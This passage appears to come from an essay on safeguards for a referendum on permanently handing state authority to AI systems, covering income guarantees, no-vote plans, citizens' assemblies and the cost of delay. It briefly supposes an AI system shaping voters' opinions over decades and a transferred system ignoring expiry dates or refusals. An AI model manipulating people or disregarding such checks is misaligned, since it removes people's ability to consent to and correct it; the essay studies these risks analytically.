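People who would go hungry after a no vote cannot freely refuse, so parliament could guarantee everyone an income whatever the result. In the bargain over 100 units between the public and the owners of AI systems, the public got only 12.5 when its fallback was 5 and the owners' was 80. If the law raised the public's fallback to 20 at the owners' expense, the owners' fallback would be at most 80. If it were 80, the two fallbacks would add up to 100, so a deal could add nothing and the public would have no reason to trade away the courts.

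But the law has to be hard to repeal. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend out of its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A fund with its own assets that politicians can't spend would be safer than a promise to pay.

### A refusal that works

Before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the government told most departments not to plan for a vote to leave. A parliamentary committee later called this gross negligence. A referendum on a handover should come with a plan for a no vote, including who would run the power grid the next day. Otherwise voters may choose yes because nobody has prepared an alternative.

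A written plan may not be enough once the state no longer needs people as soldiers, officials and taxpayers. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written rights that no one can enforce. People should therefore still staff the army and the data centres when the country votes on a handover, so that they could enforce a vote against it.

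### When opinion has already been shaped

All these safeguards depend on voters having views of their own. If an AI system has taught them, advised them and supplied their news for thirty years, even an honest vote may mainly reflect its influence. A second vote would reflect the same influence, which would also make a supermajority easier to reach.

One safeguard is to ask people for their views early and compare any later agreement with them. But early views can be uninformed, and they can remain influential. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* imagines a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that had called air pollution important and climate change a long-term problem. People might still be citing that conclusion today. A permanent assembly that can revisit its conclusions would help, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on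 AI* recommends one for Britain.

Researchers can also compare people who have heard from different sources. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compares 202 Americans who discussed AI regulation in October 2025 with 273 who hadn't. A country could go further and randomly assign several thousand people to hear about the handover for three months from its supporters, its critics or both. If 75% of those who heard from supporters said yes but only 45% of those who heard from critics did, the national result would depend heavily on which side people had heard more from. If all the groups said yes, the result would be much more convincing. But three months of hearing from critics can't undo thirty years of schooling or the influence of the culture that all the groups grew up in.

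A third approach is to require a separate majority among people who don't depend on the system, much as changes to the Swiss constitution need a majority of cantons as well as of voters. People who don't depend on the system could refuse without losing much, but they may also know the least about how well it works. If they made up 5% of adults, a little over 2.5% of adults could block the change. Eventually, everyone might depend on the system, leaving nobody to vote in this group.

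None of these methods can show whether a system shaped people's opinions of it or people learned from experience what it was like. People who have lived with a good system should think better of it than people who haven't, so a gap between users and non-users doesn't prove that anybody manipulated the users. All three methods work best before the system is in use everywhere.

### What the safeguards would cost

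Delaying a handover to put safeguards in place can lead to deaths, but ministers can avoid most of them by taking an AI system's advice while keeping the power to reject it. Suppose AI government would save 20,000 lives a year through better hospitals and safer roads, and the safeguards take six years. Losing the whole benefit for that time would mean 120,000 deaths. If ministers use the system but reject good advice often enough to lose 5% of the benefit, the delay leads to 6,000 deaths. That is still a terrible number, and whether the delay is justified depends on how likely the safeguards are to prevent a mistake. If they remove a 1% chance of a permanent system that would cause 20,000 deaths a year, they save an expected 200 lives a year and make up for the delay after thirty years.

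A country that is careful alone may also lose to a less careful one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. OpenAI says that pausing training in September 2026 had a "real competitive cost". Companies still take some precautions alone. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. These delays are much shorter than the time needed to hold two referendums with an election in between.

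In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argue that rivals who would all prefer a slower race need a way to verify that the others have slowed down, and a witness they all trust. They propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to provide some of that trust. The assembly would first have to win the confidence of Washington and Beijing.

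The objection about rivals also applies more to building AI than to giving it authority. A state could develop AI as fast as its neighbours and still let judges overrule the AI's decisions, and slower appeals seem unlikely to make the state lose a war. The objection is strong only where speed decides the outcome, as in some military decisions.

No existing state would pass these tests. Landemore points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of declaring them void. She uses this to defend an imperfect global consultation run through chatbots, which slower assemblies of people could later amend or replace. This defence works only while somebody can still make corrections, so it doesn't cover a permanent handover.

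The strict safeguards are justified only for permanent transfers. For a two-year trial in which an AI system drafts the budget, honest information, an expiry date and staff who can take over would probably be enough. A permanent transfer needs much more. Once it had happened, expiry dates, trained officials and the power to refuse would protect people only if the system respected them, so people would have to rely almost entirely on the precautions they had taken before the vote.
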